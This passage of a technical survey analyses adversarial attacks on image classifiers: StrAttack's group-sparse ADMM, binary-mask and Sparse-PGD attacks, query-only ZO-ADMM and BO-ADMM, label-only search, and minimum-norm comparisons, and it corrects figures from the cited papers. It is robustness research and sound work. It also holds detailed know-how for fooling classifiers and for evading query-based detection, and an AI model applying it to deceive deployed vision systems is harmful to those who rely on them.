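Let v be the part of z − s_y inside one group. The group copy there has to minimise

τ‖y‖₂ + (ρ/2)‖y − v‖₂².

Apart from the weight τ, this is the distance subproblem for the plain ℓ2 norm. Among all vectors of a given length, the one closest to v points in the same direction as v, so the update changes only the length, reducing it by τ/ρ, or to zero if it is smaller than that:

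y = max(1 − τ/(ρ‖v‖₂), 0) · v.

This is soft thresholding applied to the length of a block instead of to single entries. Take τ/ρ = 0.5 and the 2 by 2 block

| | |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 |

The block's length is 1, so the group update halves every entry. Soft thresholding each entry at 0.5 would instead leave 0.3 in the first pixel and zero in the others. If the block were scaled by 0.4, its length would be 0.4 and the group update would set all four pixels to zero.

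In the published settings τ is 2 and ρ is 1, so the threshold is 2. A typical finished ImageNet perturbation is shorter than that, with an average length of 1.06 over the whole image. Without the dual variable, the update would set every block of such a perturbation to zero. The dual variable therefore has to build up to a length of 2 in every block the attack ends up changing.

At a solution, the gradient of the loss must balance the subgradient of the penalty. When no pixel is at its limit, a block can change only if the length of the margin gradient within it exceeds τ/c, which is 0.8 on ImageNet, where c = 2.5. The attack therefore selects regions where the classifier is sensitive to the pixels collectively, even if it is not especially sensitive to any one of them.

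### Memory for overlapping groups

Fixed tiles have arbitrary borders, so a sensitive region may straddle four tiles. Overlapping groups avoid this, but each pixel then appears in several groups, so the group update no longer splits into separate blocks. Xu and colleagues make it separable again by giving each group its own copy of the entire image. Each copy is penalized only on its own group, and all copies must equal z.

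These copies take up a lot of memory on a large image. The table gives the memory needed for a 13 by 13 mask on a 299 by 299 colour image, in single precision and including a dual variable for each copy.

| Stride | Groups | Full copy per group | Only the group's own pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 729 | 1.6 GB | 3 MB |
| 2 | 20,736 | 44 GB | 84 MB |
| 1 | 82,369 | 177 GB | 334 MB |

The formulation in the last column stores 507 values per group instead of 268,203, a factor of 529 fewer. It solves the same problem because a full copy has no penalty outside its own group and therefore matches z there.

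The extra entries also slow the attack. In the linearised z-update, each one adds a term (ρ/2)(zⱼ − z_{k,j})² for its pixel value j, whose only effect is to keep zⱼ near its previous value. With a stride of 1, a pixel away from the edges belongs to 169 groups, but all 82,369 copies act on it. This reduces the step size in the first iteration from 1/176 to 1/82,376.

Xu and colleagues report results for overlapping groups only on the two sets of small images, where the full copies need a few megabytes. They used 3 by 3 groups with a stride of 2. On CIFAR-10, the average number of changed values was 562, up from 487 with the separate 2 by 2 groups, while the ℓ2 distance fell from 0.353 to 0.328. Because the group size changed too, the overlap may not be the only cause.

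### A second pass with fixed pixels

The first pass minimises a mixture of the ℓ2 norm and the group penalty, so its result is generally not the smallest ℓ2 perturbation for the pixels it selects. A second pass corrects this. It sets the smallest changes to zero, with a cutoff at the 3 per cent quantile of the nonzero values, and allows only the remaining values to change. Then it drops the group penalty and runs ADMM again from the first result. (The printed rule compares δ with the cutoff, which would discard every negative change, so an implementation should compare |δ|.)

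This pass needs only the distance copy and the classifier copy, both fixed at zero outside the selected set. With one tie to z instead of three, the first step size rises from 1/8 to 1/6. The second pass found a successful perturbation in 73 per cent of cases. It could also refine the output of any other attack that leaves some pixels unchanged.

### How StrAttack performed

Xu and colleagues attacked 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. They targeted all nine wrong classes for each image, for 9,000 attacks per dataset. On ImageNet they attacked 100 images with nine random targets each, for 900 attacks. The table shows the averages for random targets, where both attack methods always succeeded.

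| Dataset | Attack | Values changed | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | 493 | 21.3 | 1.90 | 0.528 |
| | StrAttack | 119 | 18.1 | 2.16 | 0.470 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | 2,956 | 12.1 | 0.347 | 0.036 |
| | StrAttack | 487 | 7.1 | 0.353 | 0.050 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | 263,140 | 198 | 0.679 | 0.030 |
| | StrAttack | 52,328 | 152 | 1.06 | 0.075 |

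On CIFAR-10, StrAttack changed a sixth as many values at almost the same ℓ2 distance. On ImageNet it changed a fifth as many, but the ℓ2 distance was 56 per cent larger and the largest change was two and a half times as large. The paper's abstract describes the distortion as similar to that of the best existing attacks, but this is not true of these ImageNet results. The text also describes StrAttack's ℓ∞ distance on CIFAR-10 as the lowest, but the Carlini–Wagner attack's is lower.

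The small changes in the Carlini–Wagner perturbations matter. When Xu and colleagues kept only the largest changes, matching the number StrAttack makes, just 6.7 per cent of the perturbations still worked. This is a harsh test, though, because they did not re-optimise the remaining values.

The same paper uses class activation maps to check whether the perturbations fall on meaningful parts of the image. These maps mark the regions that contribute most to a classifier's decision. The paper divides the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation inside those regions by the norm of the whole perturbation. Over 500 ImageNet examples, this ratio averaged 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for Carlini–Wagner.

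Another experiment used a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. StrAttack ran its second pass with no weight on the ℓ2 norm and with each change limited to ε. Over 5,000 untargeted attacks, it succeeded in 10 per cent of cases at ε = 0.3 and 99 per cent at ε = 0.4. The Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞ attack reached 10 and 96 per cent, and an iterative gradient-sign attack 9 and 94 per cent. StrAttack changed 279 of the 784 pixel values on average, compared with 723 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 654 for the gradient-sign attack. Confining the perturbation therefore did not lower the success rate on this network.

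### Binary masks

The group penalty influences how many pixels change but does not fix the number. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, set it in advance. They write each entry of the perturbation as a magnitude aᵢ times a switch bᵢ that is either 0 or 1, and solve

minimise ‖a ∘ b‖₂² + λ · loss(x + a ∘ b) over a and b, subject to Σᵢ bᵢ = k and b ∈ {0,1}ⁿ,

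where ∘ multiplies entry by entry, λ weights the loss and k is the number of values that may change.

Gradient descent cannot handle the on–off switches directly. A method called ℓp-box ADMM replaces them with two continuous conditions: every bᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and b lies on the sphere

‖b − ½‖₂² = n/4.

Within the box, each entry differs from ½ by at most ½, so the squared differences sum to n/4 only if every entry is 0 or 1. The intersection of the box and the sphere is therefore the set of binary vectors.

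ADMM uses a separate copy of b for each condition. The box update clips each entry, and the sphere update rescales the vector from the centre. For b = (0.9, 0.6) and zero dual variables, the box copy stays at (0.9, 0.6), while the sphere copy moves to (1.19, 0.67). The copies can only agree at a corner such as (1, 1) or (1, 0). The updates of a and b still involve the network, and each takes 2,000 gradient steps in each of ten rounds. With up to six values of λ, an attack can take 240,000 gradients, more than any of the attacks of Zhao and colleagues. Fan and colleagues say that these inexact updates rule out a convergence guarantee, though the algorithm always converged in their experiments.

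They set k to roughly the number of values that the Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack changes. For random targets on ImageNet, their attack changed 56,218 values with an ℓ2 distance of 0.719. StrAttack changed 58,581 with a distance of 0.974, and the Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack changed 70,885 with a distance of 1.117. All three attacks succeeded every time. This is a fairer test of StrAttack than cutting down a dense perturbation, and StrAttack still beat the Carlini–Wagner attack on both measures.

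StrAttack did much worse on a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. Fan and colleagues report in their *Supplementary Material* that it succeeded 52 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the other two attacks. One possible reason is that StrAttack's settings depend on the scale of a network's gradients. It was also the slowest, taking 1,443 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 1,139 for the binary-mask attack and 319 for Carlini–Wagner ℓ0.

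The entries of a binary mask can also be grouped. Fan and colleagues divided images into 350 irregular regions that follow visible edges and added the sum of the mask's ℓ2 norms over these regions to the objective. With k unchanged, the perturbations became more concentrated and larger.

### Newer attacks without ADMM

Most later attacks on groups of pixels do not split the problem. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) penalises the number of changed groups instead of their lengths. It alternates gradient steps on the loss with a proximal step that keeps or removes each group, so it needs no second copy of the perturbation and no dual variable.

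*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) also multiplies magnitudes by a binary mask, but handles the mask more simply. Each possible position of a group has a continuous score, and the attack selects the highest-scoring positions, up to a fixed number. A transposed convolution places a chosen pattern, such as a square, a row or a letter, at every selected position. Where two patterns overlap, the pixel is switched on, so overlapping groups need no extra copies. The attack updates the scores with gradients that ignore the selection step. If the mask stays the same for three iterations without success, the attack resets the scores to random values.

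One 5 by 5 patch lowered the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 93.9 to 1.7 per cent. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, two 10 by 10 patches lowered accuracy from 83.0 to 4.6 per cent. Such patches can be conspicuous because each pixel may take any valid value. But a perturbation shaped like the letter "A", covering 1,747 pixels, lowered accuracy to 3.8 per cent with no value changing by more than 8/255. Sparse-PGD is a fixed-budget attack, so it would have to be run at several budgets to find the smallest number of groups.

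ATOS is closer to StrAttack, as it also minimises a penalty on overlapping groups. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, replace the count of changed groups with

Σᵢ (1 − exp(−‖δ[i]‖₂²/(2σ²))).

A group of length 0.5 adds 0.12 to this sum when σ = 1 and almost exactly 1 when σ = 0.1. The attack starts with a large σ, which makes the function smooth and convex, and reduces it in stages until the sum is close to a true count. Ordinary gradient descent is enough at every stage, and rounding to 8 bits at the end sets the smallest changes to zero.

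Heshmati and colleagues compared StrAttack with a version of ATOS that also limits the size of the changes. The table gives the number of changed pixels, not changed colour values. The hardest target is the class to which the network assigns the lowest confidence.

| Network | Goal | StrAttack: success | StrAttack: pixels | ATOS: success | ATOS: pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | untargeted | 100% | 170 | 100% | 101 |
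| | hardest target | 100% | 301 | 100% | 172 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | untargeted | 100% | 9,324 | 100% | 1,342 |
| | hardest target | 97.9% | 22,894 | 100% | 3,455 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | untargeted | 100% | 6,111 | 100% | 1,249 |
| | hardest target | 100% | 17,672 | 100% | 3,829 |

ATOS also had the smaller ℓ∞ distance in every row, and its running time ranged from about half to twice StrAttack's. On CIFAR-10, the homotopy attack did worse than both, succeeding in 63 per cent of untargeted cases and taking over a thousand times as long as StrAttack. When the size of the changes was not limited, the closest competitor was GSE, an accelerated gradient method. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, it changed fewer pixels than ATOS but spread them over more blocks.

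An attack can also build the structure into the perturbation itself. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents FogFool, which adds artificial fog to satellite and aerial images. FogFool adjusts the fog in 20 gradient-sign steps, blurring it after each one to keep it smooth. It does not minimise a norm, and it uses neither ADMM nor split Bregman, a closely related splitting method common in image processing.

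*Non-Lipschitz Attack* (2023), which targets individual pixels, still uses ADMM. The attack repeatedly shrinks the set of pixels that may change, and ADMM solves the problem in each round. On average, the attack changed about 14 per cent fewer pixels than the ℓ0 version of the fast minimum-norm attack by Pintor and colleagues.

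## Attacks that can only query the classifier

Only one of ADMM's three updates, the classifier update, involves the network. The distance and dual updates use vectors the attacker already has, so an attacker who cannot compute gradients needs to replace only the classifier update. Zhao and colleagues tried two replacements in their 2019 attack. ZO-ADMM estimates the gradient from the network's outputs ("ZO" stands for zeroth-order, which means using function values but no derivatives). BO-ADMM uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the outputs and searches that model instead of the network.

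Each query submits one image and returns either a score or probability for every class (score-based access) or only the winning class (decision-based or label-only access). The logit margin can be computed from probabilities, so a score-based attack can still use the weighted loss ℓ(z) but lacks its gradient.

### A gradient from 21 queries

ZO-ADMM draws Q random directions e₁, …, e_Q of length 1, moves a distance ν from z along each, and measures how the loss changes:

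ĝ = (n/(νQ)) Σⱼ [ℓ(z + νeⱼ) − ℓ(z)] eⱼ.

If an image has two pixels and the loss is linear with gradient (−30, −40), the loss changes by −30 per unit of distance along (1, 0). Multiplying this change by n = 2 and by the direction gives the estimate (−60, 0). Along (0, 1), the estimate is (0, −80). The average of the two estimates is (−30, −40), the true gradient. The factor n is necessary because each direction captures only part of the gradient.

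Zhao and colleagues use Q = 20, so each estimate takes 21 queries, one for each shifted point and one for z, which all the differences share. Natural evolution strategies (NES), another common estimator, compares z + νeⱼ with z − νeⱼ. This cancels the main error due to curvature but takes 40 queries for 20 directions. Dong ran NES with 100 directions, or 200 queries per estimate.

The estimate ĝ then replaces the exact gradient in the linearised update. Linearisation matters much more here than in a white-box attack, because an inner loop of 1,000 gradient steps would use 21,000 queries per ADMM iteration, whereas the linearised update uses 21.

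The published step ν = 0.5 is the length of the whole change, so it moves each of the 268,203 values of an ImageNet image by only about 0.001, a quarter of an 8-bit step. If a service accepts only 8-bit images, rounding would remove about 96 per cent of these changes when they are made to an unaltered photograph, so the attack would need a larger ν.

### Larger images give noisier estimates

Twenty directions span only a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions. For a linear loss, the gradient estimate is correct on average, but with Q directions in n dimensions its typical error is √((n − 1)/Q) times the length of the true gradient.

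| Images | Pixel values, n | Error relative to the gradient | Cosine of the angle to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 12 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | 116 | 0.009 |

A cosine of 1 would mean a perfect direction and 0 a useless one. On ImageNet the estimate is almost entirely noise. Reducing the error to the length of the gradient would take n − 1 directions, about as many queries as measuring every pixel value separately. The attack still works because the errors point in different directions from one iteration to the next and partly cancel, while the small correct part adds up.

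*Zeroth-Order Online Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (2017) gives the theory behind ZO-ADMM for convex problems. With one direction per gradient estimate, the bound on the error after T iterations is proportional to √n/√T. Averaging Q directions changes this to √(1 + n/Q)/√T. For a fixed number of queries, using more directions leaves fewer iterations, so the bound is lowest near Q = √n, which is 28 for a digit and 518 for an ImageNet image. On ImageNet, Q = 20 gives a bound only 2 per cent above the minimum, while Q = 1 gives one about 40 per cent above it.

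### A model of the loss

BO-ADMM does not estimate a gradient. It treats the whole classifier objective,

F(z) = ℓ(z) + (ρ/2)‖z − u‖₂²,

as an unknown function and models it with a Gaussian process, which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for F at every point. The prediction depends on a covariance function C, which says how strongly the values at two points are related. Zhao and colleagues use the Matérn 5/2 function,

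C(z, z′) = θ₀² (1 + √5 r + 5r²/3) exp(−√5 r), with r² = Σᵢ (zᵢ − z′ᵢ)²/θᵢ².

Each θᵢ is a length scale for one pixel value. The correlation between two values of F is 0.52 at r = 1 and 0.03 at r = 3.

Suppose the attack has observed the values y at k points. Let K hold the covariances between those points, let c hold their covariances with a new point z, and let σₙ² be the variance of the observation noise. The model predicts

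mean m(z) = cᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

variance σ(z)² = θ₀² − cᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹c.

The next query goes to the point with the largest expected improvement over F⁺, the lowest value so far:

EI(z) = (F⁺ − m)Φ((F⁺ − m)/σ) + σφ((F⁺ − m)/σ),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of a standard normal variable. Searching for this point uses the model, not the network, so it takes no queries.

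The formula can favour large jumps. Suppose θ₀ = 1, there is no noise, and the only observation so far is F = 2. At r = 1 the model predicts a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.85, so the expected improvement is 1.01. At r = 3 the mean is 0.06 and the standard deviation is almost 1, so the expected improvement is 1.95. The model's prior mean is zero, which is also the loss of a successful perturbation, so it predicts low losses at points far from the data.

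A large enough change to an image tends to alter the classifier's label, but the model is a poor guide to small adjustments. It has 784 length scales for a handwritten digit, yet the attack makes an average of only 52.1 queries before it succeeds. Zhao and colleagues attribute the attack's large perturbations to imprecise control, which is consistent with this explanation.

### First success and the distance afterwards

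The 2019 experiments ran 1,800 targeted attacks on each set of small images. The main baseline was ZOO, which estimates derivatives one pixel value at a time and uses them in the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Images | Attack | Success | ℓ2 distance | Queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | ZOO | 98.8% | 1.977 | 12,161 |
| | ZO-ADMM | 98.3% | 1.975 | 493.6 |
| | BO-ADMM | 87% | 7.7 | 52.1 |
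| CIFAR-10 | ZOO | 97.6% | 0.361 | 9,982 |
| | ZO-ADMM | 98.7% | 0.417 | 421 |
| | BO-ADMM | 84.1% | 5.29 | 46.3 |

On the digits, ZO-ADMM used 96 per cent fewer queries than ZOO and reached nearly the same ℓ2 distance. The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack's distance was only slightly smaller, at 1.962. On CIFAR-10, the reduction in queries was as large, but ZO-ADMM's distance was 16 per cent greater than ZOO's. At 21 queries per iteration, ZO-ADMM needed about 24 iterations for a digit and 20 for a CIFAR-10 image.

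BO-ADMM needed even fewer queries, but its perturbations were four times as long on the digits and 13 times as long on CIFAR-10. On a digit, a length of 7.7 corresponds to a typical change of 0.28 per pixel, more than a quarter of the range from black to white. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes ZO-ADMM as outperforming BO-ADMM, which is true for distance and success rate but not for the number of queries.

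The query counts and distances in the table were probably measured at different points in the attack. In score-based ZO-ADMM, the distance rises until the first success. The loss is then zero and no longer counteracts the distance update, which shrinks the perturbation. With the published CIFAR-10 settings, each distance update shrinks it by 1 per cent, so halving an unnecessary part of the perturbation takes at least 70 iterations, or nearly 1,500 queries. The attack therefore seems unlikely to reach a distance close to the white-box result after only 421 queries.

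BO-ZO-ADMM combines the two methods, using Bayesian optimisation for the early iterations and gradient estimates for the later ones. Zhao and colleagues report that it reached ZO-ADMM's distance with 380 queries on the digits and 320 on CIFAR-10, compared with 493 and 421 for ZO-ADMM. The saving of about a quarter is hard to interpret, because ZO-ADMM's figures count only the queries up to its first success.

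On ImageNet, the comparison includes attacks that also avoid estimating every derivative separately.

| Attack | Untargeted: success | Untargeted: queries | Targeted: success | Targeted: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 90% | 15,631 | 78% | 2,110,000 |
| Query-limited attack (NES) | 100% | 4,785 | 98% | 34,128 |
| Bandits | 94% | 1,259 | – | – |
| ZO-ADMM | 98% | 891 | 97% | 16,058 |

The bandit attack reduces the number of queries by assuming that successive gradients are similar and that neighbouring pixels have similar derivatives. ZO-ADMM uses 29 per cent fewer queries than the bandit attack and, in targeted attacks, about half as many as NES. Most of its 99 per cent reduction in queries relative to ZOO in targeted attacks therefore comes from using random directions and few gradient steps, which do not require ADMM.

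The paper's appendix gives 1.6 × 10⁵ queries for ZO-ADMM on ImageNet, and both this figure and the one for the NES attack are ten times the targeted figures in the main table. A separate comparison in the appendix gives ZO-ADMM 16,390 queries, so the main table is probably right and the exponents in the appendix wrong. The same part of the appendix reports average ℓ2 distances of 3.5 for ZO-ADMM and 4.8 for the NES attack. The NES attack limits the largest change but does not minimise a norm. The 2018 white-box ADMM attack averaged 0.568 on the same type of network, so estimating gradients increased the distance much more here than on small images.

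The distance update is as easy to change as in the white-box attack. On the digits, switching from the ℓ2 version to the ℓ1 version reduced the ℓ1 norm from 22.09 to 10.5 and raised the ℓ2 distance from 1.93 to 2.71. The ℓ0 version changed 18.5 pixels on average. Its printed ℓ2 distance of 9.72 is impossible, because changing that many pixels by at most 1 each gives an average distance of at most 4.3. The figure may be a squared norm, since its square root, 3.12, is within that limit.

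### Searching with labels alone

With label-only access, the loss is −1 if the classifier assigns the image to the target class and 1 otherwise. A small change to the image usually doesn't change the label, so the loss stays the same. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (2026) points out that an attack with access to scores can follow small changes in confidence, which labels don't show.

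Zhao and colleagues smooth this loss by averaging it over N = 10 randomly shifted copies of the image. If three copies belong to the target class and seven do not, the average is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. If a slight change to the image moves a fourth copy into the target class, the average falls to 0.2. The attack can then estimate a gradient as before, but each value of the loss takes ten queries, so each gradient estimate takes 210.

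Smoothing helps only close to the boundary. In n dimensions, a random direction has a component of only about 1/√n towards the boundary, so a random shift of length 0.5 on ImageNet typically moves the image 0.001 closer to it. If the boundary is much further away than that, every shifted copy gets the same label and the estimated gradient is zero.

An attack that started from the original image would usually have no useful gradient estimate to follow. The label-only version therefore starts with a perturbation that turns the original into an image from the target class, so it succeeds immediately but at a very large distance. The distance update then moves the image towards the original until some of the shifted copies leave the target class, and the estimated gradient starts to counteract the update. The distance tends to fall from the start, unlike in the score-based version.

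Zhao and colleagues count the queries needed to reach a given distance, because a count of queries to first success would be meaningless here. On the digits, ZO-ADMM reached a distance of 2.166 after 7,603 queries, while the boundary attack, a random walk along the decision boundary, needed 25,328 to reach 2.21. ZO-ADMM therefore used 70 per cent fewer queries, although the paper gives the reduction as 62 per cent. On CIFAR-10, ZO-ADMM reached 0.415 after 6,213 queries and the boundary attack reached 0.421 after 16,720, a reduction of 63 per cent, which matches the paper's figure.

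Targeted attacks on ImageNet succeeded 94 per cent of the time and took 1.52 million queries to match the distance ZOO reached at its first success. An earlier label-only attack took 1.89 million queries and succeeded 92 per cent of the time.

### Query efficiency in recent benchmarks

These query counts are no longer competitive. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023; updated 2025) tests 29 query-based attacks, but not ZO-ADMM or BO-ADMM. The leading attacks guide their queries with a surrogate, a similar network whose gradients the attacker can compute. An ADMM attack could do the same by changing only ĝ.

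Among score-based attacks that rely on random search, Zheng and colleagues rank Square Attack first. It adds random squares to the image and keeps those that lower the loss. In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025), it averaged about 197 queries in untargeted attacks on one ImageNet network and failed on 0.3 per cent of images. ZO-ADMM's 891 queries came from a different network, so the two counts are only roughly comparable. The attacks also differ in aim, since Square Attack looks for any success within a fixed budget. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) reports that Square Attack succeeded on every image tested from three datasets, but with much larger perturbations than the paper's own method, which optimises a smoothed objective.

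Label-only attacks still need far more queries than score-based ones. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports thousands for label-only attacks and dozens for strong score-based attacks. Defences that compare successive queries, such as the one in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026), can also detect attackers who send long runs of similar images. ZO-ADMM's queries would be easy to group because each gradient estimate uses many slightly perturbed copies of one image.

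Label-only attacks have improved greatly since 2019. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) look for the direction in which the boundary is closest and use momentum to speed up the search. After 20,000 queries, their targeted attack on ImageNet had a mean ℓ2 distance of 12.69 on Inception-v4. Shrinking the search space by restricting the random directions to 9,408 dimensions reduced this to 7.38. On a Swin Transformer, a more recent type of network, the restricted version reached 3.79. The appendix of the 2019 paper reports a distance of 3.92 for ZO-ADMM after 1.5 million queries on a third network.

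Images of the target class can supply search directions as well as a starting point. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to propose many different directions and tests each with a single query. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 and 5,000 queries, its targeted label-only attack succeeded on 40.2 per cent of ImageNet images with one example of the target class and 77.4 per cent with 30. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.03, its success rate with one example was 81.0 per cent against an ordinary network but only 5.7 per cent against an adversarially trained one.

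In the 2019 experiments, adversarial examples made on a substitute network fooled the target only 30.6 per cent of the time on the digits and 8.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. But if the attacker has good surrogates, queries may add little. *TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark of attacks that combine several surrogates, covers 17 settings and finds little or no benefit from refining the examples with queries to the target. This is consistent with the results of Zheng and colleagues, because they compare surrogate-guided attacks with query-only attacks.

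## How ADMM compares with other minimum-norm attacks

In 2018, Zhao and colleagues called their ADMM attacks the strongest so far under all four norms. They found smaller perturbations with ADMM than with nearly every other attack they tried, but they ran ADMM with a very large search and chose weak defences. Later attacks use some of the same techniques as ADMM and need far fewer passes through the network.

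### The white-box tests of 2018

Zhao and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, which reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on the digits and 80 per cent on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they used a pre-trained Inception v3. The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ tests used 1,000 images from each of the two smaller datasets, with all nine wrong classes as targets, and 100 ImageNet images, with nine random targets each. The ℓ0 test used 500 images from each of the smaller datasets and no ImageNet images.

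The table gives average distances for random targets. Every attack in it succeeded every time.

| Norm | Images | Compared with | Its distance | ADMM's distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Handwritten digits | Carlini–Wagner | 17.48 | 15.71 | 10% |
| | CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 19.6 | 18.8 | 4% |
| ℓ1 | Handwritten digits | EAD | 12.5 | 10.61 | 15% |
| | CIFAR-10 | EAD | 6.39 | 5.00 | 22% |
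| | ImageNet | EAD | 165.5 | 92.7 | 44% |
| ℓ2 | Handwritten digits | Carlini–Wagner | 2.002 | 1.873 | 6% |
| | CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.347 | 0.337 | 3% |
| | ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 0.681 | 0.568 | 17% |
| ℓ∞ | Handwritten digits | iterative fast gradient | 0.233 | 0.178 | 24% |
| | CIFAR-10 | iterative fast gradient | 0.015 | 0.0114 | 24% |
| | ImageNet | iterative fast gradient | 0.0128 | 0.0059 | 54% |

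The EAD attack minimises the elastic net. Zhao and colleagues used the version that returns the example with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which is the fair choice here.

ADMM's advantage tends to grow with the difficulty of the target. On ImageNet, the reduction in ℓ1 norm was 14 per cent for the easiest of the nine targets and 51 per cent for the hardest. On the digits, the reduction in ℓ0 norm rose from 1 to 18 per cent.

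### What the results support

The norm of any successful perturbation is an upper bound on the minimum norm, regardless of which algorithm found it or how long the search took. If both attacks faced the same images and targets, the ImageNet results show that the Carlini–Wagner perturbations had norms at least 20 per cent larger than necessary on average.

The averages cover only successful attacks, which affects one of the comparisons. For the hardest ImageNet targets, ADMM's average ℓ2 distance was 0.701 with 97 per cent success, while Carlini–Wagner's was 0.866 with 100 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives ADMM's success rate as 100 per cent.) ADMM therefore failed on three of 100 images, and those three would have to need perturbations averaging 6.2 in length, about nine times ADMM's reported average, to raise its overall average to 0.866. Excluding the failures probably lowers ADMM's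 average a little, but is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

The ℓ∞ results are less informative because the competitor, the iterative fast gradient method, was weak. It took ten equal steps, and Zhao and colleagues repeated it over a fine grid of budgets and kept the smallest budget that succeeded. They describe Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack but give no results for it, so their claim to outperform Carlini and Wagner in every type of attack is unsupported for this norm.

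The ADMM ℓ2 attack computes about ten times as many gradients as a typical Carlini–Wagner run, but computation is harder to compare in the 2018 paper because it does not list the steps it gave to Carlini–Wagner or EAD. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Rony, Granger and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack with 1,000 and with 10,000 steps for each of nine loss weights. The median distance was 0.40 on CIFAR-10 and 0.57 on ImageNet with either number of steps. A longer run would therefore probably not have closed the 17 per cent gap on ImageNet. Using the extra gradients for restarts from different points might have helped more, since each ADMM iteration also gives the inner search a new starting point.

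The defences in the 2018 tests were weak too. One was defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened probabilities of another network and makes the logits larger by roughly a factor of T, the training temperature. This scaling preserves the order of the logits, and therefore the sign of the margin. All four ADMM attacks and Carlini–Wagner succeeded every time, but the paper gives no distances for this test. Distances would have been useful because multiplying the logits by T has the same effect as multiplying the loss weight c by T, and three of the four ADMM attacks use a fixed c.

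For the other defence, Zhao and colleagues made 9,000 adversarial digits, added them to the training set with correct labels, and retrained the network. The ADMM ℓ2 attack still succeeded every time, although it needed larger perturbations. This defence is much easier to beat than the training method of Mądry and colleagues. All the added digits were made against the network before retraining, whereas Mądry's method makes new adversarial examples against the current network throughout training.

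Retraining on ADMM examples raised the distance more than retraining on Carlini–Wagner examples did, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to ADMM being the stronger attack. But they measured both networks with ADMM, so the network retrained on ADMM examples may just have learned to resist the kind of perturbation ADMM produces.

Attacks can fail much more often on strongly defended networks. In tests by Rony and colleagues, the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack succeeded on only 3 per cent of images against a digit network trained to resist large ℓ∞ perturbations. Running the attack for ten times as many steps barely changed its overall success rate on the digits. The 2018 ADMM attack uses the same loss and also searches with Adam, so it could fail in the same way. StrAttack, the grouped ADMM attack, succeeded in only about half of its attempts on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

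### One multiplier instead of one per pixel

Rony and colleagues' own attack, ALMA, also uses an augmented Lagrangian, but it has only one copy of the perturbation. It has a single multiplier, μ, for the requirement that the network misclassify the image, rather than a dual variable with an entry for every pixel value.

This multiplier serves the same purpose as the loss weight c, which the ADMM attacks still have to set in advance or search for. This may be why Rony and colleagues list StrAttack among the penalty methods and say that nobody had previously investigated augmented Lagrangian methods for adversarial attacks.

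ALMA measures misclassification with a scaled margin. For an untargeted attack, this is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, divided by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. In the earlier example, the network gave "cat" 5.0, "dog" 3.2 and "ostrich" 1.1. If "cat" is correct, the scaled margin is 1.8/3.9 = 0.46. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the scaled margin unchanged, so distillation would not affect the balance between the loss and the norm.

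Write m for the scaled margin and ω for a parameter that controls how sharply the penalty rises. ALMA adds to the distance the penalty

P(m) = μm + μωm² + ω²m³/6 when m ≥ 0, and μm/(1 − ωm) when m < 0.

The slope of this function at the current m becomes the new estimate of μ. Both parameters start at 1. If m = 0.46, the attack is failing and the slope is 1 + 0.92 + 0.11 = 2.03, so μ rises. If m = −0.46, the attack is succeeding and the slope is 1/1.46² = 0.47, so μ falls and the norm term can shrink the perturbation.

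A standard augmented Lagrangian method minimises the distance plus the penalty almost to convergence before each update of μ. Rony and colleagues found that alternating between these inner and outer loops was too slow to compete with attacks that finish in a few hundred iterations, and that a good test for ending the inner loop was hard to design. ALMA therefore updates μ after every gradient step.

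That made μ jump repeatedly to high values, and the perturbation grew each time. A running average fixes this. In a run of 1,000 iterations, the new μ is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the slope, so the two cases above give 1.10 and 0.95. On one digit, averaging reduced the final ℓ2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71.

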